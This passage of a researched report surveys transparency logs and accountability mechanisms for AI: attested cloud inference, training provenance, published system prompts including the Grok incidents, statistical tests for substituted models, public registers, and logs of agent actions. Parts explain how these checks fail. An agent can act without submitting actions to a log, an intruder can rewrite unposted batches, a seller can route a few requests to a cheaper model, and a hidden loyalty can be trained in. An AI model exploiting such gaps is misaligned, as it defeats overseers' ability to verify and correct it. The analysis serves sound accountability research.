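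Other critics were more concerned about Google. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who called the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". He asked what would happen if a government ordered Google to do something that Apple would have fought in court. Someone asked on Apple's developer forum how users could tell where the service had processed a request (*Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*). Apple's announcement doesn't answer either question.

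Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, gave the closest thing to a reply at a conference later that month. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), he argued that Apple had refused to lower its requirements, and had worked with Google so that attestation covered the whole machine and was backed by hardware from several independent companies. This is a reasonable answer to the loss of Apple's chip. In one respect the new design depends less on a single company, because Apple was the only chip maker in the old one.

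It is a weaker answer to Sandhu, because Google still controls the buildings. Flashbots, which develops software that relies on attestation, warns that someone with physical access to a server can break the protection, for example by placing a device on the connection between the processor and memory. Users therefore have to trust the hosting company as well. Requiring evidence from two chip makers doesn't remove this danger if one person in the building can tamper with both chips. Google would find it hard to target a particular user, because the load balancer receives nothing that identifies the user or the phone, but this would not protect people whose requests happened to reach a compromised machine.

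### WhatsApp, Google and a smaller service

WhatsApp's Private Processing lets people use Meta's AI on messages, for example to summarise an unread conversation. Another company keeps the software log, which is an important advantage over Apple's design. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the app checks the server's attestation against this log and connects only if the software is listed. Cloudflare runs the log and records hashes of code before Meta puts it into use, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

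Cloudflare's log has entries for models as well as programs, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security review that Meta commissioned, states that the log includes hashes of the prompts given to the model. These entries come closer than Apple's software log to recording two of the most important decisions, releasing a model version and changing its standing instructions. However, Meta keeps the models private. A new hash can show an outsider that something has changed, but not whether the change was a corrected spelling mistake or a new rule about which political questions to avoid.

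An audit by the security firm Trail of Bits rated as highly severe both the inability of outsiders to rebuild the server images and a failure to enforce separate categories in the log. The auditors also noted that log entries did not expire. Because an append-only log keeps the entry for a flawed version forever, phones need a separate signal to reject that version. Meta provides it through revocation lists, much like those used for certificates.

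Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025, initially for features on its Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says it publishes hashes of its server programs in a ledger before they handle requests, but the phone does not check the ledger. Google hired NCC Group consultants to review the system. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), describes a chain of trust that stays inside the company.

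The phone has a built-in public key. A Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that have an authorisation token. Another Google system, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The phone therefore relies on Google to check the attestation. If Google made Borg Prime approve a server running altered software that was missing from the ledger, the phone would still send its data. Browsers similarly accepted unlogged certificates before they required SCTs.

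Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system gives strong protection against individual insiders, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project but still had to rely on Google for parts of the evidence. For example, they lacked permission to check that a crashing program did not save private data, so Google staff crashed three programs while sharing a screen. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations in a later version.

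Tinfoil, a smaller service, uses Sigstore, an existing public log for software. The customer's software checks both the hardware's signature and the log entry. A company can therefore copy this part of the design without building its own log or making its own phones.

| Service | Who keeps the log | What the log covers | Does the user's software check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Server software | Yes |
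| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Cloudflare | Server software, models and prompts, among other things | Yes |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google | Server programs | No, in the 2025 version |
| Tinfoil | Sigstore | Server software | Yes |

### Logging how a model was built

These services identify the software that answers a request, but a model's behaviour comes largely from its training. If someone inserted a secret loyalty during training, a log of server software would record the hash of the code that runs the model but would not reveal the change. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system, designed at Intel Labs, that records how a model was made.

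Atlas treats training as a series of steps, such as cleaning the data, training the model and testing it. Before each step, it hashes all the inputs, including data, code and settings. The step runs in an isolated part of the processor, and the hardware can attest to the software inside. Atlas then hashes the results and signs a record of the step. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the steps form a chain. Atlas stores the records in a Merkle tree, using software from Sigstore.

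Suppose a hospital buys a model that a supplier trained on medical notes. The hospital could check that the model it received came from the recorded training step, then follow the chain back to the dataset. If the cloud provider had swapped the dataset or skipped a step, the hashes or attestations would not match. But if the supplier had chosen a poisoned dataset from the start, Atlas would record its hash like any other, so someone would still have to examine the data.

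Spoczynski and colleagues tested the system by adapting two small existing models instead of training new ones. Training took less than 8% longer in every test. At that rate, a 100-day run would take up to eight extra days or need the equivalent in additional machines. Checking the records took longer for larger models, although storing earlier results cut the time by up to half. The researchers call these tests preliminary and leave training spread across many machines to future work, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of how much the system would slow training for the largest models. Attestation for the graphics chips that do most AI training was still difficult to integrate.

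Atlas assumes that the organisation running the log is honest and that the hardware has no known flaws. It also excludes physical attacks on the machines. Its guarantees therefore don't cover a company that trains a model on its own servers, runs its own log and wants to deceive outsiders.

### What a software log leaves out

Anyone reading a new entry in Apple's log can learn that Apple has approved a new software image, and can compare the old and new programs once Apple publishes them. The entry doesn't record who requested or approved the change, or why. A change made under a secret government order could therefore look just like a routine repair.

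The log also contains nothing about what people ask the model to do. Apple designed the service to delete each request after answering it, and its servers have no general-purpose logging that could retain requests. This protects users' privacy from Apple, but it would also hide an official's use of such a service to plan an attack on political opponents. Forethought's proposal for government use of AI instead requires a lasting record of each use.

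These systems meet the condition that somebody refuses unlogged acts, but mainly for changes to the software behind a consumer service. The phone's refusal doesn't affect customers who want a model without safeguards, or staff who use the model inside the company.

Public logs may reassure people more than they should. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports a user study in which greater transparency made people more comfortable sharing personal data, but participants had misconceptions about what that transparency meant.

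All of these designs require trust in the companies that make the hardware. If a chip maker misused its signing keys or lost control of them, the keys could be used to vouch for software that a machine was not running. Certificate authorities hold a similar power, but browser makers can remove an authority and its customers can switch to another within weeks. An AI company that stopped trusting its chip maker might have to replace its servers.

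Anderson and colleagues considered reducing this dependence by computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, or by splitting each request among several companies so that none of them can read it alone. Researchers have made both work for simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

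## Published AI prompts and public registers of AI use

Users of most AI services can't make the check that an iPhone makes before it sends a request to Apple's servers, so they have to rely on what the operator publishes. Some companies publish the standing instructions they give their models, called system prompts, and some governments list the AI systems that public bodies use. The AI systems work the same whether or not these records are accurate.

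### The changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Users could find the instruction because xAI did not hide the system prompt. Babuschkin defended this openness, writing that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

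On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. Much of the evidence was on X, the company's own platform, which seems to have deleted many of the replies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to make its reviews stricter, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code along with the history of its changes.

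For a while, outsiders could follow xAI's edits to Grok's prompt. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, compared versions from one week in July 2025. On 9 July xAI deleted a line encouraging Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. A similar line reappeared on 12 July. On 15 July xAI told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, explains that Grok had been searching for Musk's or xAI's opinions when users asked for its own.

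The repository had already proved incomplete in a more serious incident earlier in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours, and quoted an instruction telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison notes that this text appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He could spot the omission only because xAI had quoted the text. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he urged it to automate the updates.

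In autumn 2025 GitHub showed that xAI had last changed the repository on 2 September. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gives December 2025 as the date of the latest update. The index lists prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a few other features, but none for the characters that Grok can play. 404 Media found some of the character prompts when Grok's website exposed them. One instructed the model to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

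In July 2026 xAI published the code and prompts of its programming assistant, Grok Build. Willison found that the release was a single upload with no earlier versions, so readers could read the current instructions but not see how they had changed.

### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has committed to logging changes to them. Anthropic and xAI were the only companies that published any system prompts among the eight in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), and again among the nine in the 2026 index.

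A history of this kind is useful to people outside the company. Neumann and colleagues used it to show that within months Anthropic went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to forbidding graphic content. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, converted Anthropic's page into separate files so readers could compare versions. In August he quoted a passage about export controls from the Claude Opus 5 prompt (Willison, 2026). The passage tells Claude to give a fair account, offer no opinion and refer users to Anthropic's site for newer information. Readers can judge whether that is fair treatment of a subject on which the company has its own views.

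The published prompts don't cover customers who connect their own programs to Claude through its API, and they omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, such as web search. They also don't cover the special models that Anthropic supplies to US national security agencies, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, "refuse less" when handling classified material. Someone worried about privileged access would most want to read about the omitted versions.

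Neumann and colleagues note that companies may keep prompts secret to protect proprietary methods and to make it harder for users to get around safeguards. Regulators may see more than the public does. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that accept its safety chapter agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model. OpenAI and Google have signed the code, although neither publishes its prompts.

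### Why a published prompt isn't proof

A GitHub repository resembles a certificate log in that the hash of each saved version depends on the versions before it, so anyone who kept a copy would notice if xAI rewrote the history. But the hashes cover only what xAI uploads, so they can't be used to detect an instruction it left out. The dates don't help much either, because whoever creates a version can set its date. Willison used this feature to put Anthropic's old prompts in order.

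Even an accurate published prompt only partly determines a model's answers. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have retrained the model or otherwise adjusted its output. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about these other controls too.

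Users can ask a model for its instructions, as they did with Grok in February 2025, but the answer is weak evidence. When a user of the more expensive Grok 4 Heavy asked for its prompt, the model refused, then agreed that its instructions forbade it to answer. Willison first took this as a sign of secrecy. He later added that the website might have failed to display the text, or the model might have been searching the web and finding the prompt of ordinary Grok 4, and he concluded that outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

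### Testing which model answers

Outsiders can also compare large numbers of answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this for models whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama. Many companies sell access to these models. A seller can run a model more cheaply by rounding its weights to fewer digits, but this changes some of the answers, and the seller may not tell its customers.

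The tester downloads the original weights, runs the model, and sends the same prompts to this reference copy and to the seller. Both give varying answers to the same prompt, so the test has to compare two distributions of answers. Gao and colleagues use a score called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are two from the seller, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average over many pairs. If the seller runs the same model, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, so the score is zero on average.

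Suppose that the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and that k is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. The reference model says "yes" 90% of the time and the seller's model 60%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two of the seller's with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. So:

MMD² = 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18

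To check whether a score could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the score, repeating this many times. If the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the models differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the method on models that they had altered in known ways. Using about ten answers per prompt, it detected the changes with a median success rate of 77.4%. They then tested commercial services offering four Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of 31 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, you would expect one or two false alarms among 31, so chance is a poor explanation for 11. The test doesn't show why a service differs. The seller might have deliberately used a cheaper version or made a mistake in its software.

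A 2026 study, *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked at "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. It combined the same equality test with LLMmap, a program that identifies models from characteristic patterns in their answers. The equality test covered three services and eight model configurations, using mathematics problems, science questions and harmful requests. The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official versions on both the mathematics and science questions. The study warns that passing the test shows only that a service matched the official model on the sampled prompts, not that it always supplies that model.

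A dishonest seller can exploit this. Suppose that it sends only 5% of requests to the inferior model in the example and the rest to the real one. The difference between the two distributions shrinks to 5% of its former size, and the score depends on the square of the difference:

0.05² × 0.18 = 0.00045

The score is 400 times smaller, so a tester would need far more answers to distinguish it from chance. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines this tactic and another, in which the seller recognises test questions and answers them with the genuine model. The paper finds that tests based only on text have trouble with subtle or adaptive cheating, and discusses hardware attestation as a possible remedy.

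The tests also need a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Meta's weights are public, and a reseller's GPT-5 can be compared with OpenAI's, but outsiders have no independent copy of GPT-5 to compare with OpenAI's own. They can compare new answers with saved ones to detect changes in the model, but a company has many good reasons to change its model.

| What the company or seller does | Does the published prompt reveal it? | Can a statistical test reveal it? |
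|---|---|---|
| Edits the instructions and publishes the edit | Yes | Sometimes, by comparison with saved answers |
| Edits the instructions secretly | No | Sometimes, but not what the edit says |
| Runs a cheaper version of an open model | No | Often |
| Sends a few requests to a cheaper model | No | Only with very many samples |
| Gives one customer looser safeguards | No | No, unless that customer takes part |

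In principle, a tester could check Anthropic's published prompts by sending them to Claude through the API and comparing the results with those from the ordinary app. But the results could differ even if the published text is accurate, because it omits the tool descriptions.

### Government registers

Public registers of AI use cover the organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies must register these systems before putting them on the market, and public bodies must register their use of them. The public can read most entries, but those on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section open only to the European Commission and certain national authorities.

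The EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The number of register entries will therefore be a poor measure of compliance before the end of 2027. After that, a rejected applicant who learns that an employer used an unlisted system could complain to a national authority. For the secure section, outsiders cannot tell a missing entry from a confidential one.

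British public bodies describe their algorithmic tools using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the government publishes the completed records. In February 2024 it announced that central departments would have to take part. That November, the Guardian (2024) reported that no department had registered a system since the announcement, although public bodies had signed dozens of contracts for AI and algorithmic services. By January 2025 there were 33 records, according to *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Journalists found the omissions by comparing the register with public records of the contracts.

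In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 required federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses. The order exempts AI embedded in common commercial products, as well as defence and national security systems, which matter most to concerns about a coup.

*Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (Government Accountability Office, 2023) reviews the earlier inventories. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of the 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate information. The auditors work for Congress rather than the executive branch, so their review is better than relying on the agencies' own word. But they can compare an inventory only with documents and what staff tell them, so they may miss a tool that nobody mentions.

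These registers mostly lack one of the five conditions suggested by the certificate record, which is that unlogged acts are refused. A benefits office can run an unregistered program for years without any computer rejecting its decisions.

### National registries of frontier models

Some proposals would make registration a legal condition of using a model. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that developers of the largest models confidentially report each model's size, training methods, data and known capabilities to a government office. Using an unregistered model would be illegal for companies, individuals and government bodies. Customers could ask the developer for evidence of registration, much as browsers check for SCTs, though customers would have to do this themselves rather than rely on software.

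McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, later worked out the design in more detail. Developers would register a model before deploying it and review the entry twice a year. Each entry would include the computing power used in training, safety test results, and how the developer protects and monitors the model. The government would fine noncompliant developers a percentage of their turnover, and outside businesses using a model would have to verify that it was registered.

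The design leaves most of the decisions in question unrecorded, with no entry for who approved a release, who received looser safeguards, or how the standing instructions changed. A company that used a model only internally might never have to register it, because the duty begins with deployment.

Hadfield and colleagues argue that registration would separate scrupulous developers from those who deserve closer scrutiny. It would do so for developers that openly refuse to register, but officials would have to learn about secretive ones some other way. The first proposal set the threshold slightly above GPT-4, a level that would now cover a great many ordinary models. A higher threshold would reduce the paperwork, but officials would have to keep revising it.

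Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* that compulsory licensing would mainly hold back academics, open-source programmers and other independent developers. They prefer a public registry of commercial AI systems, grouped by purpose, with standard measures of performance and fairness. Customers could then compare systems, and developers would compete on these measures as car makers do on safety. However, developers would run the automated audits themselves, and Grabowicz and colleagues acknowledge that developers quickly tailor systems to any published benchmark. A favourable entry might therefore be a poor guide to how a system performs in use.

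McKernon and colleagues try to meet the licensing objection by excluding licences and compulsory standards. But a registry can become a licensing system if officials can remove models from it and using an unregistered model is illegal. Hadfield and colleagues list removal among the penalties for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. A government could misuse that power against a company it disliked. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused a contract allowing any lawful use of its models. Anthropic sued, alleging illegal retaliation. A registry law would at least need to allow appeals to an independent court.

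The proposals also disagree about who should be able to read the entries. Hadfield and colleagues prefer confidential reports over the EU's public database because they want to protect trade secrets, and a collection of technical details would attract spies. But if only the government can read the registry, outsiders can't use it to hold the government to account. The government could publish a model's name, developer and registration date and keep the technical details secret. Customers could then check whether a model was registered, and journalists could ask about one that wasn't.

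## Prototypes that log AI actions and confidential decisions

Companies and public bodies can't publish every decision about AI when they make it. If an AI company lifts its model's hacking restrictions to help an electricity supplier fight off an intruder, an announcement would alert the intruder. A confidential registry avoids this by excluding the public altogether. Alternatively, the company can publish a cryptographic commitment on the day of the decision, which hides the content but lets the public check later that the company hasn't changed it, and reveal the content afterwards.

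### Committing to a decision before revealing it

Suppose that the company writes a record m: "3 March: hacking restrictions lifted for Northfield Power until 30 April, approved by the head of security." It then picks a long random number s, called a salt, and publishes a commitment:

c = SHA-256(s ‖ m)

The public sees only 32 meaningless bytes. If a court asks about the decision a year later, the company gives the judge s and m, and the judge hashes them and compares the result with c. If the company had changed even the date, the hash would not match c. The company can let the judge check this in private or publish s and m so that anyone can.

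Without the salt, outsiders could guess the secret. Someone who knew the usual wording and had a list of the company's 5,000 customers could hash the record with each name in turn until one matched. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, a protocol for recording AI decisions, warns of this risk because its own records use unsalted hashes. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, an internet draft that proposes a format for company registers of AI systems, requires a fresh salt of at least 128 bits for every field of a record:

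c = H(n ‖ 0x00 ‖ s ‖ 0x00 ‖ v)

Here H is the hash function, n is the field's name and v is its value. Committing to each field separately lets a company show a regulator the customer's name without showing the reason for the decision. Including the field's name stops the company from presenting one field's commitment as another's.

Publishing a commitment doesn't force a company to open it, and the company could claim to have lost the salt. Reilly's draft has organisations erase personal data from a permanent register by destroying the value and its salt, so that nobody can open the commitment. The same step would destroy evidence of an improper decision. A dishonest company could also post two commitments, one describing the customer as a security firm and the other as a political consultancy, and later open whichever suited it. To prevent this, the rules would have to allow only one entry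 per decision and require the company to open every entry eventually.

Symantec's disputed option to remove the private part of a site's name from certificate logs protected its customers' plans, but it also removed what an owner needed to recognise a bad entry. An owner who saw a redacted certificate for a name somewhere under example.com couldn't tell whether it was for a test server or a copy of the login page. An AI company that hides details likewise has to leave enough visible for somebody to notice an odd decision. Reilly's draft makes a system's purpose, its model and the degree of human oversight public, but by default it hides which role in the organisation is accountable, the detail that readers interested in abuses of authority would most want to know.

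### Sealed surveillance orders

American courts have faced a similar problem with surveillance. Judges often seal the orders that let investigators collect someone's electronic records so that the suspect does not find out, and they can forbid technology companies to tell their customers. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a remedy that builds on a judge's suggestion that courts publish a cover sheet with a few facts about each case.

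In their system, the judge posts a commitment to the order on a public ledger. The investigating agency posts a commitment to its request to a company such as an email provider, and the company posts one to its response. The parties also post zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. For example, an agency could prove that its request stays within the judge's order without disclosing the suspect, the company or the crime. The courts can choose how specific these statements are, and so how much the public learns.

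The public also wants totals, such as the number of orders issued in a year. Frankle and colleagues calculate them with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. Their version follows the structure of the courts, with judges splitting their figures among the higher courts. In a simplified, invented example with three higher courts, one judge has issued 7 orders and another 5. Each judge splits the figure into three random-looking shares that add up to it, ignoring the thousands.

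| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Sum without the thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with 7 orders | 412 | 903 | 692 | 7 |
| Judge with 5 orders | 250 | 118 | 637 | 5 |
| Court's total | 662 | 21 | 329 | 12 |

Each court publishes only its total, and the three totals give the correct answer of 12. Neither judge's figure becomes public unless all three courts pool the shares they received.

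Frankle and colleagues built prototypes, measured the performance of the proofs and the joint calculations, and concluded that both were efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary. They tested only computing performance, not whether judges and agencies would post their commitments. The proofs also cover only the committed documents, so they wouldn't reveal whether a provider had privately handed over extra files.

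AI companies could use the same method to publish the combined number of exceptions they had granted to governments without revealing how many each company had granted. If the number rose from three one year to 40 the next, a legislature would see the increase and could ask why.

Ryan's *Making Decryption Accountable* (2017) deals with an official who has a decryption key and could use it without telling anyone. His scheme keeps the key inside a trusted hardware device. The device decrypts a message only after it receives proof that the request is in a log and that the log has only grown since the last request. It stores the log's latest root hash, so if officials show the device one log and the public another, the mismatch can be detected. The people who encrypted the data can therefore learn that someone has read it.

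An AI company could apply this to a version of its model without safeguards by encrypting the weights and letting the device release them only after a logged request. But after one logged request, staff would have a decrypted copy that they could use any number of times. The scheme would work better if the weights stayed inside protected hardware and each session needed its own log entry.

### Logging what AI agents do

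Several researchers have built logs for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a file system or a web browser. These logs mostly record what an agent did, but they can also show who allowed it. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their computers, and presents PunkGo, a program that keeps one.

An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks whether the user has allowed that kind of action on that file. If the user has asked to approve such actions, PunkGo waits for the answer and records it along with the request. It adds the action to a Merkle tree and gives the agent a receipt. The median time to record an action was 0.7 milliseconds for file reads and about 1.3 milliseconds for other actions, and the program handled about 400 actions a second. An inclusion proof from a log of 10,000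 entries had 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Generating that proof took 19 milliseconds because the program loads every hash first, and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical.

Nobody outside the user's computer holds or checks this log. Someone with full control of the machine could stop PunkGo, edit the database and rebuild the tree, much as the intruder at DigiNotar could edit the company's logs. PunkGo can export signed top values for others to keep, but it does not yet publish them. The log can therefore help a user who distrusts the agent, but a bank that distrusts the user could not rely on it.

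Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, designed a system for disputes between organisations. If one company's agent asks another company's agent to change a database, and the change destroys data, each company has a motive to rewrite its log. The recorder stores the action that the agent proposed, the rules that applied, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources the agent had read, the software version, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

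The recorder links each event to the previous one by its hash and groups events into batches. For each batch it computes the top value M of a Merkle tree and combines it with the previous batch's value:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

It posts only the 32-byte value R_t to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. Anyone who receives an event and its proof can check them against the blockchain without trusting either company. The operator still holds the events, so getting them requires its cooperation or a court order. It can encrypt each event under a separate key, which lets it show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

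The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the blockchain work on a test network and estimated that 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one event a second, an intruder could rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of history, because the recorder would not yet have posted that batch.

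In tests on an artificial log of 10,000 events, the researchers changed, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions. The hash links between events did not reveal a change to the last entry, because no later entry depended on it, but the batch values did. Only the blockchain revealed a second, contradictory log. The tests did not compare the blockchain with other ways of publishing the values. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties agree beforehand on who runs it.

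### Logging decisions to allow or refuse

A company's software can also log whether it allowed a request to an AI model. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, asks when a company can truthfully claim to have evidence of such a decision. If the software responds before saving the record, a crash between the two steps can lose the evidence, but waiting for the storage device to confirm that the record is safe delays every response.

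Beshane's program lets the operator choose whether to wait for confirmation of storage, and gives the client a signed receipt that states whether it waited. With four requests at a time, waiting raised the median delay from 141.9 microseconds to 16.0 milliseconds and cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. These figures come from one laptop-class processor and a simple text-matching rule. Beshane's earlier version made performance claims that the released code did not reproduce, so the new paper's narrower claims and detailed measurements are welcome. The delay would hardly matter for rare decisions such as granting a customer looser safeguards.

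The operator keeps and signs Beshane's log, and no outside witness countersigns it. An auditor with the right key can check a receipt against the signed batches, but the operator could still show different batches to different auditors.

The AIREP protocol focuses on what each record means. If a manager orders an agent to stop, an ordinary log might contain only the line "agent stopped". Abak separates the decision to stop it, the delivery of the instruction, the action a program took, and the observed effect. The records could therefore show that the manager gave the order, without any evidence that the agent received it. They also contain hashes of the authorised action and the one carried out, so that a mismatch is visible.

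AIREP has three levels of assurance. The lowest shows only that a record is internally consistent, which a forged record could also be. The middle level requires a signature from a key the reader already accepts. Only the highest requires an independent witness to sign the latest hash in the chain. Abak's trial, which modelled an existing agent's approval system with 11 invented scenarios, reached the middle level using test keys. An outside developer's checking program gave the expected result in 17 of 18 cases, and Abak attributes the mismatch to an error in the expected result. Abak did not measure speed or storage.

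### MedLog in four health systems

The largest trial with real users comes from medicine. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedLog, which creates a record each time a medical AI model runs. Its nine fields cover identifying details and times, the model version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, intermediate results, the output, what happened afterwards, and feedback.

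| Place | What the model did | Patients | Records | A finding from the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 15 | 3,406 | Alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering |
| San Diego | Answered questions for reports on sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 | Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average |
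| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | Accuracy fell during severe weather |

Staff in Bern used the records to decide to stop sending doctors alarms from a new patient's first hour, when doctors were already watching closely. The records also revealed a dangerous fault that staff could not see at the bedside. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the last laboratory test went from under two hours old to more than 22 hours old. A doctor might have been reassured by a falling score that reflected only old data.

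Other results are harder to interpret. Doctors in Bern ordered more blood tests after an alarm, but they might have noticed the signs that triggered the alarm and ordered the tests without it. The trial in Vietnam had only 15 patients.

These findings are good evidence that detailed logs help an organisation that wants to find its own mistakes. They provide little evidence that logs would expose an organisation trying to hide its mistakes, because each health system can keep its full records under its own control. Noori and colleagues suggest pooling records with patients' identities removed so that researchers could compare hospitals, but the researchers would still depend on what the hospitals chose to share.

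### When the record is false from the start

A log can preserve false claims as well as true ones. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of work combining AI with cryptography and blockchains, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the idea that blockchains can identify AI-generated images. They write that a blockchain provides "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". Someone could display an AI-generated image on a screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The signature would be valid, and a blockchain would permanently record the image as a real photograph.

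The same objection applies to the designs for AI decisions. In PunkGo, the agent carries out an action itself and then reports a hash of the result, and PunkGo doesn't check whether the report is correct. AIREP's comparison of authorised and completed actions is also reliable only if the program that acted reports accurately. If a company mislabelled a customer on the day of the decision, the record it opened for a judge years later would still match its commitment.

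Certificate logs largely avoid this problem because they record the certificate itself. The SCT covers the contents of the certificate that the browser receives, so an authority can't log a harmless certificate and use its SCT with a false one. Most entries in AI logs instead describe events. A company can reduce the problem by logging hashes of what it deploys, such as the weights, standing instructions or account settings file, and having machines reject anything that doesn't match. However, a hash can't show that a customer is what the company says it is.

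Even a false entry has some value as evidence. Reilly admits that a register can't detect "a determined liar", but it does record when the lie was told and who signed it. The company can't replace the entry with a better excuse after a scandal. If a customer, a cloud provider or an embedded evaluator keeps a separate record of the same event, an investigator can compare the two.

### Acts that nobody records

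An organisation can hide a decision by leaving it out of the log. The log would still be consistent, like a certificate log that omits a certificate. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder. It can expose the removal of a whole batch from the chain, but not an event that never reached it.

Zhang does claim that PunkGo's log is complete, but only for actions that an agent submits while it has permission and has not used up its allowance. An agent that changes a file directly, without submitting the action, leaves no entry. PunkGo also doesn't log attempts that it rejects for lack of permission, so its log would not show an agent repeatedly trying to open forbidden files. Zhang suggests comparing the log with the operating system's own records of activity, but has not built this.

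MedLog can intercept calls at the gateway through which a hospital's software reaches its models, so staff don't have to remember to log anything. It writes its first message before the model answers, so it also records runs that fail. But a doctor who uses a chatbot on a private phone bypasses the gateway.

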